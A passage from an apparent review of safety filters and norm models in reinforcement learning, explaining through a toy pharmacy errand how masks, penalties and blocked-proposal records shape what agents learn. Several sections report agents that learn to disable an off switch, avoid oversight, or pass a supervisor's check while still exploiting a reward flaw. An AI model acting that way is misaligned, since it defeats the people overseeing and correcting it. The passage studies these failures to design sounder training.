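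The same problem occurs with physical drones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used a filter that simulates a small drone's path a few steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that keeps it within set limits. A controller trained without the filter followed its route poorly once the filter was on. Such controllers can repeatedly push against a limit as the filter corrects them, which causes jerky motion called chattering. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately, but its training reward also penalized each correction, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

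Filters added after training don't always hurt task success. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) adds a filter with an exact simulator to already trained robot policies. Safety rose by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points across all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. In three combinations, all using the policy $\pi_{0.5}$, task success changed by less than 3 points in either direction. A likely reason is that a robot arm about to knock something over can often reach its target by a slightly different movement, whereas the pharmacy agent would have to go back to the counter.

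### Learning the values with the filter in place

Kalweit and colleagues repair the problem by changing one part of the rule for learning action values. When the agent estimates what the next situation is worth, it considers only the actions that the filter will allow there:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\max_{a'\,:\,v(s',a')=0}Q(s',a')$$

In the back room, the only such action is leaving, so the calculation for the counter becomes:

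$$Q(\text{counter},\text{enter})=0+0=0$$

The reward hasn't changed. Queueing is still worth 6, and theft would still be worth 10 if the agent could commit it. The agent now queues and stays out of the back room because nothing it is allowed to do there is worth anything. This filter changes the policy, unlike one added later. The learning algorithm determines what the agent learns about the theft itself.

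At each learning update, the method must check whether each action available in the next situation is allowed, but the agent doesn't have to learn from experience that forbidden routes are bad. Kalweit and colleagues tested this on small decision trees with one to ten tempting but unsafe branches. To find the best policy, their agent needed 25% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning when there was one such branch, and up to 90% fewer when there were ten.

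The repair assumes that the agent will act under the filter it trained with. *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore trains and deploys each policy with the same filter, so that the policy learns to avoid actions the filter would override.

### A proof that training under a filter need not cost reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter need not leave the agent with a worse policy than it could have had. A common worry is that filters do this by interfering with learning.

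Their designer starts with a set of failures that must have zero probability, unlike the violations in the previous section, which were only limited on average. Some other situations make a later failure impossible to rule out, such as driving towards a wall too fast to brake. Excluding both these and the failures leaves the largest set of situations from which the agent can stay safe forever. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside that set.

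A perfect filter $\phi$ takes the agent's proposed action and returns the action the agent will carry out. It must always return a safe action, and it must return the proposed action unchanged if that action is already safe.

The theorem has three parts. An agent that trains under such a filter never fails, even while learning. Any learning algorithm known to converge on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter. If a policy's reward is within some small amount $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered world, then the same policy, run through the filter in the real world, earns a reward within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy's.

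The last part follows from comparing two ways to choose an action in a situation $s$:

$$\max_{a}\Big[r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]=\max_{a\ \text{safe}}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]$$

On the left, the agent may propose any action and the filter corrects it, while on the right the agent chooses only from the safe actions. $\mathbb{E}\,V(s')$ is the average value of the next state. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the best achievable values are the same in both cases.

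The errand illustrates the result, although it has no discounting. Entering the back room counts as safe because the agent can always leave, so even a perfect filter would let the agent in. If that filter were added only after training, the agent would still earn 0. An agent trained with the filter earns 6, the most any honest agent can earn. The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, so the standard here is 6 rather than the thief's 10.

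The proof also assumes that every training episode starts in a situation from which the agent can stay safe. It further assumes that the environment's rules, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and that the rewards are bounded. The guarantee about reward covers only what learning approaches in the limit and doesn't cover how quickly it gets there.

#### The experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated two-wheeled car. In one task, the car had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the other, it had to drive fast along a circle without crossing a wall.

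They trained the car with two filters. One used a neural network to estimate whether an action was safe. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a cautious fallback policy. It allowed the action if the car could reach a known safe state, such as a standstill. For comparison, they trained agents with constrained policy optimization and with an ordinary algorithm that ended the episode after a violation. They ran each method five times per task.

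The simulating filter allowed no violations in any run. The neural network filter allowed some, but fewer than either unfiltered method. With either filter, the final reward matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered agents. On the circle task, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because it kept the car from wasting time on crashes.

These results fit the theorem, but they come from two simple driving tasks. Oh and colleagues chose the neural filter's safety margin by trying several values and keeping the one with the highest reward and fewest violations, which makes that filter look somewhat better than it is. They didn't test an agent that got its filter only after training, so the experiments don't measure how much training with the filter helps.

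### Where a norm model falls short of a perfect filter

A learned norm model breaks both conditions for a perfect filter. A miss breaks the first because the filter lets a violation through, and the agent may then learn to seek out that violation if it brings a high reward. A false alarm breaks the second. If the norm model wrongly flags "queue and pay" as well as the theft, the agent can earn only 0, even though it could have earned 6 without breaking a norm.

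A perfect filter must also block actions that make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the back room's door locks behind the agent and the only way out is to steal a key. The filter would have to block entry. A norm model given the text "enter the back room" can't account for the lock unless the description mentions it. The norm model also only judges actions, so the designer must supply an acceptable one for situations in which it flags everything.

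The requirement that the filter stay the same is easier to meet, but ordinary maintenance can violate it. If developers retrain the norm model on corrections of its mistakes, as Delphi's developers did, action values learned under the old version may be wrong under the new one. A language model used as a judge may also give different verdicts on the same action from one call to the next.

The theorem also requires a particular form of filter, which only a hard mask with a suitable fallback has. A mixture with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 would break both conditions even with a perfect norm model, because it can let violations through and also changes the agent's choices among harmless actions. A deduction can let violations through if it is too small.

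Learned filters are also imperfect in robotics. *FAITH* (2026) trains a robot's policy under a learned filter and acknowledges that, because this filter only approximates the ideal one, its theoretical result doesn't guarantee the safety of the deployed controller. Robotics researchers can at least measure whether a car has hit a wall, whereas people have to judge whether an action violates a norm, and they may disagree.

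Part of the argument still holds for an imperfect norm model. If the model's verdicts never change and it always leaves at least one action unflagged, the same equation shows that an agent trained under a hard mask can reach the highest reward available without taking a flagged action. But the resulting policy is best only by the norm model's standard. If the model flags "take the medicine" but passes "borrow the medicine", and borrowing also gives a reward of 10, going to the back room is worth 10 again and the agent walks past the queue.

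## What does an agent learn if the filter is on while it trains?

An agent that trains under a norm filter sometimes chooses one action and carries out another. In the pharmacy's back room, it may choose to take the medicine, but the filter makes it leave. What the agent learns depends on which of the two actions the learning algorithm records and on what the algorithm assumes the agent will do next. Kalweit and colleagues' algorithm assumes that the filter will also limit the agent's next action. Standard algorithms don't, and under the same filter one of them can produce an agent that learns to queue while another produces an agent that would steal without the filter.

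### The action chosen and the action carried out

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation and the reward depend only on the present situation and action. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one more part:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

$P_A$ is the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in situation $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. A Markov decision process with $P_A$ added is called a modified-action Markov decision process. Without any interference, $P_A$ equals the policy's own probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. $P_A$ can describe a hard mask, a worn-out motor or a human who takes over the controls. Because it may depend on the whole policy, it can also describe a supervisor who inspects the policy network before letting the agent act.

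In an ordinary task, an agent can find the best policy either by maximizing total reward or by learning correct action values. Langlois and Everitt prove that these two methods can lead to different policies when the executed action can differ from the chosen one.

### Four learning rules

Three of the rules they studied have the same form. The agent carries out $a$ in situation $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$. The algorithm then updates its estimate, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far the estimate moves:

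$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{next}} - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the executed action, whatever the policy had chosen. The rules differ only in the value they use for the next situation.

| Learning rule | $Q_{\text{next}}$ | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ | The value of the best next action, even if the filter would block it |
| Virtual Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$ with $a'$ drawn from $\pi$ | The value of an action the policy would choose next |
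| Empirical Sarsa | $Q(s',a')$ with $a'$ drawn from $P_A$ | The value of the action the agent really carries out next |

Direct reward maximization does without these estimates and searches for the policy with the highest total reward:

$$\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, \pi\Big]$$

Evolution strategies work this way. They vary the policy's parameters at random, measure each variant's reward, and shift the parameters towards the better variants.

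The updates in Q-learning and virtual Sarsa don't depend on what the filter will do in the next situation. Langlois and Everitt prove that both algorithms converge to the action values of the same task without any override.

Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not the present one. Its estimate of the value of entering a room includes what the filter will do inside, but once in the room, the agent picks an action as if it were certain to be carried out. Such an agent steers towards situations where the override doesn't apply, for instance by avoiding oversight. Empirical Sarsa may also never settle on a policy. Suppose a supervisor intervenes only when the policy is certain to pick a particular action, and then substitutes a worse one. That action has the highest value as long as the policy sometimes picks something else, but not once the policy always picks it.

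Reward maximization also steers the agent towards unsupervised situations and adapts its choices to the override. Any change to the policy that raises reward counts as an improvement, including one that makes the policy look harmless to a supervisor. In an experiment where a supervisor checked a simulation of the agent, the evolution strategy found a policy that passed the check while still exploiting a flaw in the reward.

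The result for Q-learning extends earlier work. As Langlois and Everitt recount, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) that Q-learning ignores interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't ignore them, but a modified version called Safe Sarsa does. Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that people could interrupt without teaching it to resist.

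### An off switch and a bottle of whisky

Langlois and Everitt compared the rules on two small gridworlds adapted from work by Leike and colleagues. In one, the agent has to walk to a goal past a square where, half the time, a supervisor stops it for the rest of the episode. The agent can prevent this by first pressing a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky is on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards, 90% of the time, the agent makes a random move, usually away from the goal, instead of the one it chose.

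| Learning rule | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

A designer would want "no" in both columns, but none of the four rules produces that result. A rule that ignores overrides leaves the off switch alone but also fails to avoid the whisky. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated in the off-switch task, probably because the step size was fixed, but the pattern was otherwise consistent.

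Leike and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is currently following, as Sarsa does, or about another policy, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its current policy but still ignores the override.

A norm filter resembles both tasks. Its designer wants an agent that stays out of the back room because the filter blocks every useful action there, but not one that looks for places the filter can't reach.

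### A theft that never happens

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa require the agent to take every action in every situation infinitely often. A hard mask that always flags "take the medicine" prevents this. Random exploration doesn't help, because the mask removes the flagged action from the exploratory choices too.

In the errand, the estimate for taking the medicine therefore keeps the value $q_0$ that it had when training began. Leaving earns 0, so Q-learning arrives at

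$$Q(\text{counter},\text{enter}) = \max(q_0,\;0)$$

If $q_0=0$, entering is worth 0 and queueing is worth 6, so the agent learns to queue. But it has learned nothing against taking the medicine, because its estimate for that action is still the initial value the programmer set.

A high initial estimate would have ruined the errand. Designers sometimes start with high estimates so that an agent tries everything at least once. With $q_0=8$, the agent values entering the back room at 8, so it goes in on every errand, the filter blocks the theft, and it leaves with nothing. It never learns that 8 is too high. Empirical Sarsa avoids this problem because it uses the action that the agent actually takes in the back room, which is leaving. It values entering at 0 whatever $q_0$ is, as does the method of Kalweit and colleagues. Both methods leave the estimate for the theft itself at $q_0$.

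Some filters, such as a language model with inconsistent verdicts, occasionally let a violation through. Suppose that one attempted theft in a hundred succeeds and that the agent explores enough to meet the conditions of the proofs. A Q-learning agent then learns that entering the back room and taking the medicine are each worth 10, as it would without a filter. It enters every time and earns an average of 0.1 per errand, when it could have earned 6 by queueing. If the operator then removes the filter, the agent will steal the medicine on every errand.

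Under the same leaky filter, an agent trained with empirical Sarsa learns a value of $0.01 \times 10 = 0.1$ for entering, so it queues. It also learns a value of 10 for the theft, so it would steal if it started in the back room without the filter.

With a fixed deduction, an agent can break the norm more often as it trains. A softmax agent that starts with an estimate of $q_0=0$ and a deduction of 10 at first steals about once in 22,000 visits to the back room. That share rises towards one half as successful thefts raise the estimate towards 10.

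### Masks and policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the raw scores from which the policy computes its action probabilities, rather than choosing actions from a table of values. The adjustments make actions followed by high reward more likely. Langlois and Everitt report that REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, behaves differently from all four of their rules, and they leave the details to future work. Huang and Ontañón worked out what happens with hard masks.

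In their example, an agent has four equally likely actions, carries out the first and receives a reward of 1. An ordinary update changes the four actions' scores in proportion to 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. If a mask hides the third action, the proportions are 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. The masked action's score stays the same, which is the policy-gradient counterpart of an estimate that keeps its initial value.

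In the pharmacy's back room, an extreme case, the mask allows the agent only to leave. That action already has probability 1, so the update changes neither score. If the two scores started out equal and nothing else in the network changed them, the agent would steal half the time once the operator removed the mask.

Huang and Ontañón ran such a test in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent had to harvest resources, and a mask hid the map squares that held no unit the agent could command. With the mask, agents earned 40 points on every map size. Huang and Ontañón then removed the mask from the trained agents.

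| Map size | Points with the mask | Points without it | Invalid unit selections per episode without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 166 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 151 |

Episodes last at most 200 steps, so most of the agent's selections on the larger maps were invalid. The agent had still learned something about which units to use. Usually only 2 of the 576 squares on the largest map hold a usable unit, so an agent choosing squares at random would rarely have found one.

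Agents trained with a penalty for invalid actions, and no mask, had the opposite problem on the largest map. Those with a penalty of 0.01 or 0.1 learned the rule but not the task, making almost no invalid selections but averaging at most half a point. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 learned both, scoring 40 points with almost no invalid selections.

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) confirm the problem with removing masks and attribute it to the network's internal representation. Because the mask handles all invalid actions, training doesn't push the network to distinguish situations where an action is valid from those where it isn't. To fix this, they also train the network to predict which actions are valid, and use its predictions as the mask after deployment. Agents scored 43.2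 with the predicted mask and 43.9 with the true one. If the mask enforced norms, such an agent would carry a learned copy of the norm model, so its policy would still depend on a filter, and that filter would be harder to switch off.

Removing the mask could cause worse problems with norms than these experiments show. In a game, an agent without its mask wastes turns on invalid moves, which achieve nothing. But breaking a norm often increases the agent's reward, and the pharmacy agent can earn a reward of 10 by doing so without its mask.

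### Recording the blocked proposal

A filter can also let the policy propose any action and replace the bad ones afterwards. The algorithm can then learn from blocked proposals, which never occur with a mask. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) distinguish four ways to record such a step. Suppose the pharmacy agent proposes taking the medicine and the filter makes it leave instead. The designer may apply a correction penalty $c$ for the intervention.

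| What the algorithm records | Learned value of taking | Learned value of leaving | Choice in the back room without the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The executed action | Still $q_0$ | 0 | Depends on $q_0$ |
| The proposal, with the executed action's reward | 0 | 0 | A tie |
| The proposal, with that reward minus $c$ | $-c$ | 0 | Leaves |
| Both the penalized proposal and the executed action | $-c$ | 0 | Leaves |

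Recording the agent's proposal, even without a penalty, keeps the agent from getting stuck with a high initial estimate of theft's value, because it learns that attempted theft earns nothing. Adding a penalty makes attempted theft worse than leaving, so the agent avoids it even without the filter.

Without a filter, the norm penalty had to exceed 10 to stop theft in the back room. With the filter on, the agent never receives the medicine, so a penalty of $c=0.1$ is enough to teach it not to steal, and it learns this without stealing anything.

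The agent can unlearn that lesson if it keeps learning after the filter is removed. The first successful theft brings a reward of 10, and even if the penalty stays in place, the agent's estimate of the value of stealing starts to rise from −0.1 towards 9.9. A fixed policy doesn't have this problem.

Recording proposed actions also changes which overrides an algorithm ignores. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the algorithm records the action before the override, the override becomes part of the environment. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky and, by the same reasoning, would presumably learn to disable the off switch. Recording proposals therefore lets a learner plan around a norm filter, but it also gives the learner a reason to avoid triggering the filter.

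Krasowski and colleagues compared the four records on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms with ten runs each. Penalizing the proposal gave the highest reward and the lowest share of steps on which the filter intervened, whether the filter substituted a random safe action or the closest one. The researchers warn that the penalty might need careful tuning elsewhere, or fail because the agent exploits flaws in the reward.

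Penalizing proposals has a side effect in neural networks, which Zabounidis and colleagues call valid action suppression. The network uses the same parameters in many situations, so lowering the probability of an action in one place can lower it in others, including places where the action is fine. Let $s^*$ be a situation the agent hasn't reached yet, in which action $a$ is valid. They prove, for a simplified network with $n$ actions that all start out equally likely, that

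$$\pi_T(a\mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}$$

where $K_T$ adds up the downward pushes over $T$ training steps. The bound requires the action to be worse than a valid alternative wherever the agent has tried it, which a sufficiently penalized theft would be. An agent penalized for taking things in many shops might then hesitate to pick up a parcel that belongs to its owner.

### How a filtered drone flew without its filter

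*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), which showed that drones fly better under a filter if they trained with it, also tested what happens without the filter. In simulation, a small drone had to fly a figure eight in five seconds. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues set the position limits 5% inside the extent of the route, so following the route perfectly meant breaking the limits. This task is reasonably similar to the pharmacy, where the task reward also favors the violation.

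They varied three things and tried every combination: filtering the drone's actions, penalizing corrections, and starting episodes only from positions where the filter could keep the drone safe. The correction penalty grew with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - c\,\lVert u_{\text{proposed}} - u_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

$u$ is the list of thrusts for the four rotors. The algorithm recorded the proposed action rather than the corrected one. The drone trained with all three changes flew best and had the fewest violations during training, on about 0.2% of steps, compared with 83% for a drone trained without any of them.

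They then trained drones with all three changes and different penalties, and flew each drone with and without the filter. The scores measure how closely the drone followed its route, excluding penalties, and the maximum is 250.

| Training | Score with the filter | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
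| Filter, $c=0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $c=1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $c=10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $c=100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The drone that scored best with its filter on, trained at $c=1$, could hardly follow the route with the filter off. It had evidently learned to rely on the filter's corrections. At $c=10$, the average score was the same with or without the filter, but scores varied far more between flights without it. Raising the penalty from $c=1$ to $c=10$ lowered the score with the filter by only 3.4 points.

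Every version of the drone broke the limits without its filter, even those with $c=10$ and $c=100$, whose scores alone would suggest that they had internalized the limits. Higher penalties did lead to fewer violations. In the errand any positive penalty was enough, but there the agent has only two options and learns their values exactly. A drone can exceed a limit slightly, and the penalty is then close to zero because it squares the correction. This may partly explain why some violations remain.

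Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues don't report how often the filter still intervened at the end of training, but they did measure how abruptly the rotor commands changed, a sign of chattering. This fell by about two thirds between $c=0.1$ and $c=100$. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) describes a similar trend for a drifting car, whose steering the filter corrected heavily early in training and much less later. When *FAITH*'s developers stopped training the policy through the filter, the reward fell and safety got slightly worse, possibly because the policy proposed more unsafe actions.

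*CBF-RL* (2025) makes the strongest claim that an agent can internalize what the filter enforces. It combines a filter during training with a reward term that favors safe actions, and reports that a humanoid robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. Since the training used both, the result doesn't show that a filter alone would have been enough.

### Running a filter-off test

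These experiments show what a filter-off test has to measure, but none of them used a norm model. Their filters enforce physical limits or the rules of a game.

The tester should stop all learning before removing the filter. Otherwise the agent may discover during the test that theft is rewarded, and the test will measure its new policy rather than the trained one. The test also has to include situations that the agent normally avoids. The table shows how pharmacy agents trained in different ways would behave without a filter if all their estimates started at 0.

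| Training | Starts at the counter | Starts in the back room |
|---|---|---|
| Norm penalty of 5, no filter | Queues | Steals |
| Hard mask | Queues | A tie |
| Blocked proposals recorded and penalized | Queues | Leaves |
| Leaky filter, empirical Sarsa | Queues | Steals |
| Leaky filter, Q-learning | Enters and steals | Steals |

Four of the five agents pass at the counter, but only one of those four also passes reliably in the back room. A filter used in training helps an agent internalize a norm if the algorithm records blocked proposals with a penalty and the agent encounters the temptation often enough to learn from it. If the algorithm records only permitted actions, the agent may behave well on its usual route and rely on the filter everywhere else. This reliance is not a problem if the filter is always there, which *Turning Safety into Competence* and the optimality theorem of Oh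 and colleagues both assume.

A test without the filter should score task reward and violations separately. If reward falls and violations rise, as happened for the drones with weak penalties, the agent relies on the filter both to do the task and to avoid violations. If reward holds steady or rises while violations increase, the agent relies on the filter only to avoid violations. The agent has internalized the norm only if violations stay low. The tester should count violations with something other than the norm model used in training, because the agent may have learned to favor violations that model misses. In Jiminy Cricket, the tester can use the labels in the games' source code.

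If removing the filter would be dangerous, the operator can leave it on and count how many proposals it blocks. This is easier but gives weaker evidence, because the filtered agent rarely reaches the situations that matter most and a falling count is ambiguous. The policy may have stopped proposing violations, or it may have learned to propose ones that the filter doesn't recognize, as an agent trained by Saunders and colleagues did.

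## Which choice produced better behavior in direct comparisons?

The simplest comparison is to train two copies of an agent in the same game, using the norm model as a penalty for one and a filter for the other, and count each copy's violations. Three early experiments, one from 2017 and two from 2021, did roughly this. The filtered agents mostly behaved better, but in each experiment they also had some other advantage.

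### A blocker for Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a task without causing a single catastrophe, meaning something a human overseer would find unacceptable under any circumstances. Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so they chose an outcome to forbid in each of three games. The agent was not allowed to move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shoot its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, or lose a life on the first level of Road Runner.

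For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic action, the researcher sent a safe action to the game instead and gave the agent a penalty. A neural network learned to imitate these decisions from the recorded images and actions. This network, the blocker, replaced the researcher for another 12 to 24 hours of training at full speed. The blocker is in effect a norm model for a single rule in a single game. Saunders and colleagues set its threshold to avoid missing catastrophic actions, accepting more false alarms.

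The blocker also needed a replacement for each blocked action. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it carried out the agent's move without the shot. In Road Runner the agent had to choose again. The blocker never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so the agent always had an action available, even when the blocker would otherwise have blocked every one.

For comparison, the researchers trained agents that received the same kind of penalty but were no longer blocked once the human overseer had left. In Pong and Road Runner, they made the penalty larger than the most an agent could earn in a whole episode, so no agent could gain enough reward from a catastrophe to outweigh it. A penalty that large wasn't possible in Space Invaders, because the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1.

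Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with a blocker caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. Agents with only a penalty caused far fewer than the unsupervised ones, but they kept causing some in all three games. The blocker didn't seem to hinder learning. The blocked agents improved faster than the penalized ones and reached higher rewards.

### Why a huge penalty didn't stop the catastrophes

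The penalized Pong agent kept returning to the bottom of the screen even though the penalty gave it reason to stay away. Saunders and colleagues suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it learns other things. Once an agent stops making a mistake, it no longer receives examples of how bad the mistake is. Later updates can then overwrite what it learned, and it has to make the mistake again to relearn it.

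This was tested by counting how often a trained Pong agent with a blocker tried to enter the forbidden zone. The agent either kept learning or had its learning stopped, and it either chose actions at random according to its policy's probabilities or always took the most probable action. The table gives the attempts per episode.

| How the agent chooses | Learning continues | Learning stopped |
|---|---|---|
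| At random, according to its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Stopping the learning cut the attempts by three quarters, and removing the randomness as well eliminated the rest. Randomness can't be the main cause, because removing it while the agent was still learning made things worse. This is likely because an agent without randomness repeats a mistake every time it returns to the same situation, until an update corrects it.

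The agent's action probabilities support the same conclusion. After it had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept fluctuating between one in a billion and three in ten as it continued to learn.

The agent in this test had a blocker and was penalized for proposing actions that the blocker stopped. Saunders and colleagues inferred from its attempts what the agent without a blocker was doing. This inference seems reasonable, since both agents learned from the same penalty, but they tested it only in Pong.

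The table shows that an agent can retain what a penalty taught it once it stops learning, and in Pong it did so perfectly when it also stopped choosing at random. An agent that keeps learning after deployment may forget the norm at any time, so it needs a filter even if it once passed a test with the filter off. The large swings in probability also suggest that when learning stops could matter, because a policy frozen when the probability was 0.3 would be a bad one to deploy.

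### One blocker, several agents

Saunders and colleagues then attached the Pong blocker to agents that were not used to train it. Some had different network designs, one used a different learning algorithm, and another had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. A penalty, by contrast, changes only the parameters of the agent being trained, so each new agent has to learn the norm again.

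Pong is an easy case because the rule concerns only the position of a paddle, and 120 examples of catastrophes were enough to train the blocker. Road Runner has more ways to go wrong. Without oversight, the agent's death rate on the first level was 0.005 per frame. The first blocker reduced this only to 0.002 because it failed in situations unlike its training data. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among its 20,000 training images and retrained it. The rate then fell to 0.0001, a twentieth of the first blocker's rate, but the agent still died occasionally.

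Training a blocker also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the time a person needs per observation, the number of observations for each catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the blocker needs to see. For Pong this gives

$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

The middle number is low because a new agent often tries catastrophic actions. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, the number rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A well-behaved agent therefore produces few examples for training its own norm model.

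In Space Invaders, the agent responded to the penalties by staying to the left of the leftmost barrier, so the researchers got no examples of shots at the other barriers. They estimated that waiting for them would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the middle or on the right.

Saunders and colleagues gave the blocked agents the penalty too, so their experiment measures what a filter adds to a penalty rather than comparing the two. They didn't train an agent with a blocker and no penalty, so their results don't show how much of the good behavior came from the blocker alone.

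They also chose only catastrophes that the agent could avert at the last moment. In Pong, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can move up. A filter works best under these conditions, because it doesn't have to look ahead and a late intervention barely disrupts the agent's task. By contrast, the pharmacy agent in the back room fails its whole errand when the filter intervenes.

### Three text worlds

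Al Nahian and colleagues replaced the game-specific blocker with a general norm model. The model had learned to tell good behavior from bad using *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's comic strip in which Goofus always misbehaves and Gallant always behaves well. They used it without further training in three small text worlds, where the agent picks actions from a list.

In Playground World, the agent gets ready for a sports game and can help or annoy its teammates along the way, though the task requires neither. Superhero World is the bank robbery scenario, in which the shorter route is violent. Clerk World is the post office scenario, in which the agent loses the reward for a form if it helps somebody.

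For each description, the norm model returns one score for good behavior, $L_+$, and one for bad behavior, $L_-$. Either can be positive or negative. Al Nahian and colleagues used these scores in three agents and compared those agents with one that had no norm model.

| Agent | What the norm scores change | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reward | The reward $r$ | $r \times L_+$ |
| Mixed reward | The reward $r$ | $r \times (L_+ - L_-)$ |
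| Shaped | The raw score $z_a$ of each action | $z_a \times (L_+ - L_-)$ |

The two reward agents choose actions without using the norm model, as an agent with only a norm penalty would. The shaped agent learns from the ordinary task reward, but the norm model adjusts its raw action scores before they become probabilities. The norm model therefore acts as an unusual kind of filter throughout.

Which approach produced better behavior depended on the environment. In Superhero World, both reward agents almost always took the peaceful route, while the shaped agent preferred it but did not take it consistently. In Clerk World, the reward agents almost never helped anyone. The shaped agent helped considerably more but gave up task reward to do so, reaching only about 40% of the best score any agent achieved. In Playground World, about 40% of actions counted as good behavior for both the positive-reward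 agent and the shaped agent.

#### Multiplying the reward

The formulas explain much of this pattern. In Superhero World, the agent earns its task reward when it completes a stage, for example by stopping the robbers. The norm score multiplies the reward for that step, whether the agent shoots the robbers or persuades them to surrender. If the norm model scores persuasion higher, the agent earns more reward for persuading them.

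Helping a customer in Clerk World earns no task reward, so multiplying that reward by a norm score leaves it at 0. Suppose that stamping a form earns 1 and has a norm score of 2, while helping has a norm score of 5. After multiplication, stamping earns 2 and helping still earns 0. The agent also gives up the reward for a form when it helps, so the best policy is to help nobody. If the designer had added the norm score to the reward instead, a large enough weight on the score would have made helping worthwhile.

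A norm penalty wouldn't have solved this problem because stamping forms breaks no norm, so the penalty would subtract nothing from the agent's reward. An agent that should do good as well as avoid harm needs a positive reward for doing good.

The same multiplication leaves some bad behavior unpenalized. If the agent insults a customer and earns no task reward for it, the mixed reward is zero times a negative number, which is zero. An ordinary norm penalty would still apply. If a task had negative rewards, the mixed formula would make some of them positive. A robot with a task reward of −1 for breaking a window and a norm score of −2 would receive a mixed reward of +2.

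#### Multiplying an action score

The shaped agent's formula has a similar flaw. Raw action scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by a positive norm score makes it more negative. This makes the agent less likely to choose an action that the norm model scored positively.

Suppose the agent can either help a customer, which has a norm score ($L_+ - L_-$) of +1, or insult the customer, which has a score of −1. The policy gives both actions the same raw score, so without the norm model the agent would choose each action half the time.

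| Raw score of both actions | Chance of helping before shaping | Chance of helping after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −2 | 50% | 2% |

All three rows describe the same policy before shaping, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. But multiplication changes each score by an amount that depends on its size and sign, so the same norm model can make that policy polite, leave it unchanged, or make it rude. A fixed deduction avoids this because it lowers a flagged action's score by the same amount whether the score is positive or negative.

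The shaped agent did help more customers in Clerk World, so the reversal evidently didn't dominate there. It may have contributed to the agent's inconsistency in Superhero World, but Al Nahian and colleagues explain that inconsistency differently. At every step, the program picked one of the three crowdworkers' descriptions at random. The classifier got some of them backwards, so the same action could move up the agent's ranking one time and down the next.

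#### A weak judge and a loose measure

The classifier had trouble with these worlds in general. For some of the actions, the table gives its average confidence, across the crowdworkers' descriptions, that the action was good or bad.

| Action | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 |
| Annoy teammates | 0.345 | 0.218 |
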